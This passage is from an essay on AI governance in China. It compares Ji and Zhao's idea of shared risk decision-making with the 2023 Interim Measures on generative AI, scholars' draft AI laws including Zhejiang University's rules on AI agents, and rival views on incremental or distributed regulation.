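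Ji wrote in 2024 that due process needs a basic social consensus to supply "value standards for the design of procedures". He looked for this consensus in the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement then under negotiation, which he expected to rest on universal human rights. Two years later he was warning against relying on universal values. He may have changed his mind, or he may distinguish a short list of shared rights from a complete global ethics. The second reading makes his position more consistent, but it means that goal alignment still depends on some moral agreement. Countries could share a method for testing the lung-cancer model but set their own limits on missed cancers. Doctors could then learn from another country's certificate how the model performed, but not whether it was safe enough for their patients.

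## How do his views compare with China's rules and draft laws?

Under China's current rules on generative AI, companies report risks mainly to regulators, whereas Ji and Zhao want information about risks to reach everyone who takes part in a decision. Some drafts written by scholars come closer to this, especially two that Zhejiang University published in autumn 2026. But none of the drafts discussed here gives stakeholders the shared decision-making power that Ji and Zhao describe.

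Searches in Chinese, Japanese and English found no comment by Ji on the Interim Measures or on any draft AI law, though he may have made one that the searches missed. He might not agree with the comparisons below, which apply ideas from his published work.

### How the Interim Measures changed in 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the Measures on 11 April 2023 and issued the final text with six other agencies in July. In *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (2025), Kawashima Fujio describes the draft as strongly regulatory and the July text as a sudden turn towards innovation. The law firm Han Kun compared the two versions in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), and the table gives the main differences.

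| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in China (Art. 2) | Only services offered to the public in China; other research and internal use are exempt (Art. 2) |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (Art. 7) | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities (Art. 7) |
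| Security assessment | Before any service opens to the public (Art. 6) | Only for services able to shape public opinion or mobilize people (Art. 17) |
| Bad output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur (Art. 15) | Stop illegal content promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities (Art. 14) |
| Penalties where no other law sets one | Warnings, suspension or termination of the service, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Warnings, orders to correct, and suspension (Art. 21) |

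The April draft already contained a sentence supporting innovation in basic AI technology. The July version expanded this into two articles on new applications, chips, computing power and shared training data. It also provided for "inclusive and prudent" supervision, with different rules for different categories and grades of service.

The exemptions mattered most to companies. Han Kun (2023) wrote that month that they greatly reduced the burden on developers and reassured businesses that wanted to use generative AI internally. Regulators can still impose penalties under the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes, so the loss of the fines mattered less than it might seem. In *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), PwC interprets the new penalty article as a preference for guiding companies to correct mistakes before punishing them.

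In their official questions and answers on the Measures, the regulators cited a Politburo meeting that had called for an "innovation ecosystem" for general AI and for attention to risk. The meeting took place on 28 April, after the draft appeared, so the Party leadership's priorities probably influenced the revision. The new co-signatories may have had a similar influence, since they included the science and industry ministries.

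### Would the Measures satisfy Ji and Zhao?

Ji and Zhao's proposal suggests asking who learns about a risk, who takes part in the decision, and how the parties can revise it. For example, one could ask these questions about a company that offers the public a health chatbot that wrongly reassures 3 in every 100 users with serious symptoms.

Under the Interim Measures, the company must say publicly who the chatbot is for and what it is meant to do (Article 10). It must also take "effective measures" to make the service more transparent (Article 4), but it does not have to publish the error rate. Regulators can learn much more, because a company under inspection must explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms to them (Article 19). The Measures therefore narrow the information gap between the company and the state but do little to inform users.

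Users have no part in deciding how the chatbot works. They can complain to the company (Article 15) or to the authorities (Article 18), usually after something has gone wrong. Article 5 of the Measures comes closest to Ji and Zhao's idea. It encourages companies, industry bodies, universities and other institutions to cooperate on several things, including preventing risk, but it does not mention users, and cooperation is voluntary.

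The Measures are strongest on revision. The regulators rewrote their draft in three months, and Article 16 requires them to keep improving their methods and to make more specific rules or guidelines. But this agility comes from officials, while Ji and Zhao want it from the people using a system.

The exemption for internal use would probably bother them more than the missing fines. An employer that uses a generative model to rank job applicants is not offering the model to the public, so the Measures do not apply, even though the applicants bear the risk. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law fills part of this gap by letting people ask for an explanation of automated decisions that seriously affect them. The Measures would not cover the hospital with the lung-cancer model either, although medical-device rules would apply to the developer.

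Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) is harsher about the Measures. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* argues that they offer little protection to the Chinese public and that scholars have overlooked how such rules help the AI industry by conveying information and coordinating its members. If she is right, the Measures inform companies about what the government wants rather than users about what might hurt them.

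### The scholars' drafts of 2023 and 2024

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' model law of August 2023 proposes a risk-based system with two tiers. AI products and services on a "negative list" would need a permit, and all others would only need to register. A national AI authority would draw up and update the list. The system would give the authority good information about the most dangerous products and let it respond to new technology by changing the list. But the authority would make the main decision about each listed product, and Ji and Zhao would regard that as the old model of one party controlling a risk. The academy's group has since produced a second version of the model law.

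A group led by Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun circulated its own proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, in March 2024. The proposal imposes stricter duties on "critical AI" and describes situations in which developers, providers or users are liable for misuse. Article 24 lets developers train models on copyrighted material without permission if the use has a different purpose from the original and does not unreasonably harm the owner. In return, developers must clearly indicate where the data came from.

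The disclosure rule in Article 24 falls well short of risk symmetry. An illustrator could find out that a developer had used her drawings, which is useful, but she would have no say in whether the developer could use them. The disclosed information also concerns the sources of the data, so a hospital would not learn from it how often a model misses cancers.

In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), Zhang Linghan says she wants a statute modelled on the "general part" of a legal code, which states common principles and leaves details for later. China made its Civil Code this way, passing the general provisions in 2017 and the complete code in 2020. Regulators would adapt the AI rules to local practice and complete them gradually, drawing on China's experience with internet legislation.

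Zhang is closer to Ji on the form of the law than his other rivals are. Both want a unified statute that can cope with uncertainty, and Ji and Zhao's procedures could fit into her general part. But Zhang wants the law to aim at promoting development, while Ji and Zhao organize theirs around risk. She might therefore object to a procedure that let stakeholders delay a useful product. Ji and Zhao could reply that hospitals will buy more AI if they know how well it works. That is plausible, but a developer with a poor model would still have reason to resist the procedure.

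### Sun Xiaoxia and the Zhejiang drafts

Sun's essay on Chinese AI legislation, printed beside Ji's in *Twenty-First Century*, has since become the theory behind a complete draft law. Zhejiang University launched version 1.0 on 24 September 2026, with 99 articles, down from 174. According to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026), Sun attributes the risk of AI to a mismatch between what a system can do, how reliable its judgment is, and what task people give it. The draft has four levels for capability, four for reliability and three for the task.

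This is more flexible than the EU's tiers. In his essay, Sun criticizes the EU's AI Act for classifying systems by their field of use and their effects on rights while neglecting what the systems can do. He fears this leads to too much regulation of immature systems and too little of highly autonomous ones. In medicine, he wants both ability and judgment to reach the required standard before anyone relies on a system.

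The lung-cancer model would count as a high-impact case because the draft presumes that any task involving life or health is one. If it only marked suspicious areas for a radiologist, it would probably be at the lowest level of autonomy. The assessment of its judgment would matter most, and the draft ties that assessment to a specific version, use and environment. An assessor could approve the model for new scanners and reject it for older ones. Developers and users would have to repeat the assessment when the system or task changed.

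Sun told Red Star News that people should move a weak system to simpler work instead of scrapping it. For example, a hospital might let such a system choose which scans a radiologist reads first, but not which patients can go home.

Sun thus achieves much of the flexibility that Ji and Zhao want, but without bringing stakeholders together. He would probably agree with them on emphasizing particular settings and repeated decisions, and in finance and public administration he already puts audits and fair procedure ahead of efficiency. But he would answer the central question by assessing the system against standards, whereas Ji and Zhao would also ask whether doctors and patients had seen the results and agreed to the use. As with goal alignment, a technical standard cannot settle how many missed cancers are acceptable.

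Sun's approach also has a measurement problem. He admits that his team has yet to work out how to test "cognitive maturity", how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how an assessment would affect liability. Until those questions are answered, two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The drafting process is also relevant to participation. The team visited more than 20 companies and consulted ministries and experts, but Red Star News does not mention meetings with patients or consumers. Scholars who spoke to Caixin for *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) said the draft protects users' rights and addresses companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work and too many procedures before launch. Ji and Zhao would want to know whether users had complaints too.

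#### Version 2.0 and AI agents

Zhejiang University published version 2.0 of its proposed AI Law on 7 November, with new rules on AI agents. Ji had called for legislation on agents in an article that June, although nothing connects the article to the draft. Yang Feng reports the details in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* (2026), with examples from Li Wenlong, who drafted the proposal.

Users would set an agent's task, permissions and time limit in advance. An agent asked only to compare prices at two restaurants could not order a meal. If the user let it choose any dish within a budget, picking an expensive one would not by itself exceed its authority. Money transfers and other serious or hard-to-reverse actions would need human confirmation or strict limits set beforehand. Users could stop a task halfway, but this would not automatically cancel an order that was already legally binding.

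Two duties in the draft would narrow the gap between what users and companies know. Providers would have to tell users about commissions or business ties that could substantially influence an agent's choices. After a dispute, a user could request records of what the agent had permission to do, what it did and what resulted. Whoever held the records would normally have to answer within 15 working days, if necessary with a summary that protected trade secrets.

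This is probably the closest any of these drafts comes to risk symmetry, and it suits fast-acting agents better than a stakeholder meeting would. But the records help only after the event, and users have to request them and explain how they relate to their own rights. A user who didn't realize that an agent had overpaid would have no reason to request them.

Ji and Zhao would have the parties share the risk, whereas Version 2.0 would divide liability according to each company's fault, its control over the system and its contribution to the harm. Li does not want all the companies to be jointly liable simply because they were involved. The company that serves the user directly would have to accept the complaint, but it would not necessarily have to pay. This is fairer to a company that did nothing wrong, but it could leave the victim waiting while experts work out, for example, whether the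 agent or the payment system sent a bill twice.

### Should a unified law come first?

Many Chinese legal scholars have supported a general AI law for some time. In the 2024 symposium *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, the editors called faster AI legislation the mainstream academic view but noted disputes about its aims, structure and specific rules. Chen Bin's *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (2026) reports that Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, urged lawmakers at an event on 20 September 2026 to speed up a "Basic Law on AI". Like Sun, Li wants to judge risk by both the setting and the system's capabilities.

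Zhi remains the clearest opponent of going straight to a unified law. His slogan in the *Legal Daily* interview is to legislate first where the need is urgent and the rules are ready, then keep improving them. He says this approach has already dealt with problems in recommendation algorithms, generative AI and the misuse of facial recognition. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives his view some support. In its case studies of autonomous driving and financial AI, regulation moved from local experiments to national standards, with pilot projects along the way.

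Zhi and Ji disagree mainly about whether lawmakers need to understand AI before they write a general law. Zhi thinks they do. Ji and Zhao assume that much of the uncertainty about AI will remain, so they want a law that helps people make decisions despite it. If they are right, Zhi's conditions may never be fully met. But lawmakers would need some knowledge to write a procedural law too, including who the stakeholders in a hospital or a bank are and what information those stakeholders could use.

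Zhi could accept several parts of Ji's program now. He favors regulatory sandboxes, tolerance for honest mistakes, and clearer lines of responsibility between developers, providers and users. A sensible compromise would be to try Ji and Zhao's procedure in a single sector. The health authorities could require developers to disclose error rates to a few dozen hospitals and see whether doctors and patients made better decisions. A general law could then copy what worked. In November the NDRC promised a basic law alongside rules for important uses, which would leave room for this.

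Jiang's "distributed governance" poses a different challenge, because she doubts that legislation should be the main way to govern AI. In her article, companies, users and technical experts who agree on certain rules form communities that they are free to join or leave. She wants these communities to multiply into a network covering all of society.

Her best example is Tencent's AI assistant, Yuanbao. In early 2025, its user agreement gave Tencent a permanent, irrevocable license to use whatever people uploaded or generated. Users protested, and Tencent changed the terms three times between 1 and 5 March. In the end, the company said that users kept their rights and that it would not use their content to improve its models unless they opted in. The government said nothing throughout, and Jiang suggests that officials may not have had time to understand the issue.

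Ji could point to Yuanbao as proof that people outside government can make quick decisions about risk when they have the facts. But Yuanbao's users could read the agreement and easily switch to another chatbot, while a patient cannot inspect a diagnostic model's test results or shop around for a scan during an emergency. Jiang partly accepts this, since she would make transparency compulsory and give authorized public bodies and selected researchers access to platforms' data. She would probably support Ji and Zhao's duty to share information but reject a single statutory procedure for what happens next.

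Ji does not appear to have replied to any of these scholars. His accelerationism essay does not mention Sun's theory, although he and Sun spoke at the same Hong Kong forum.
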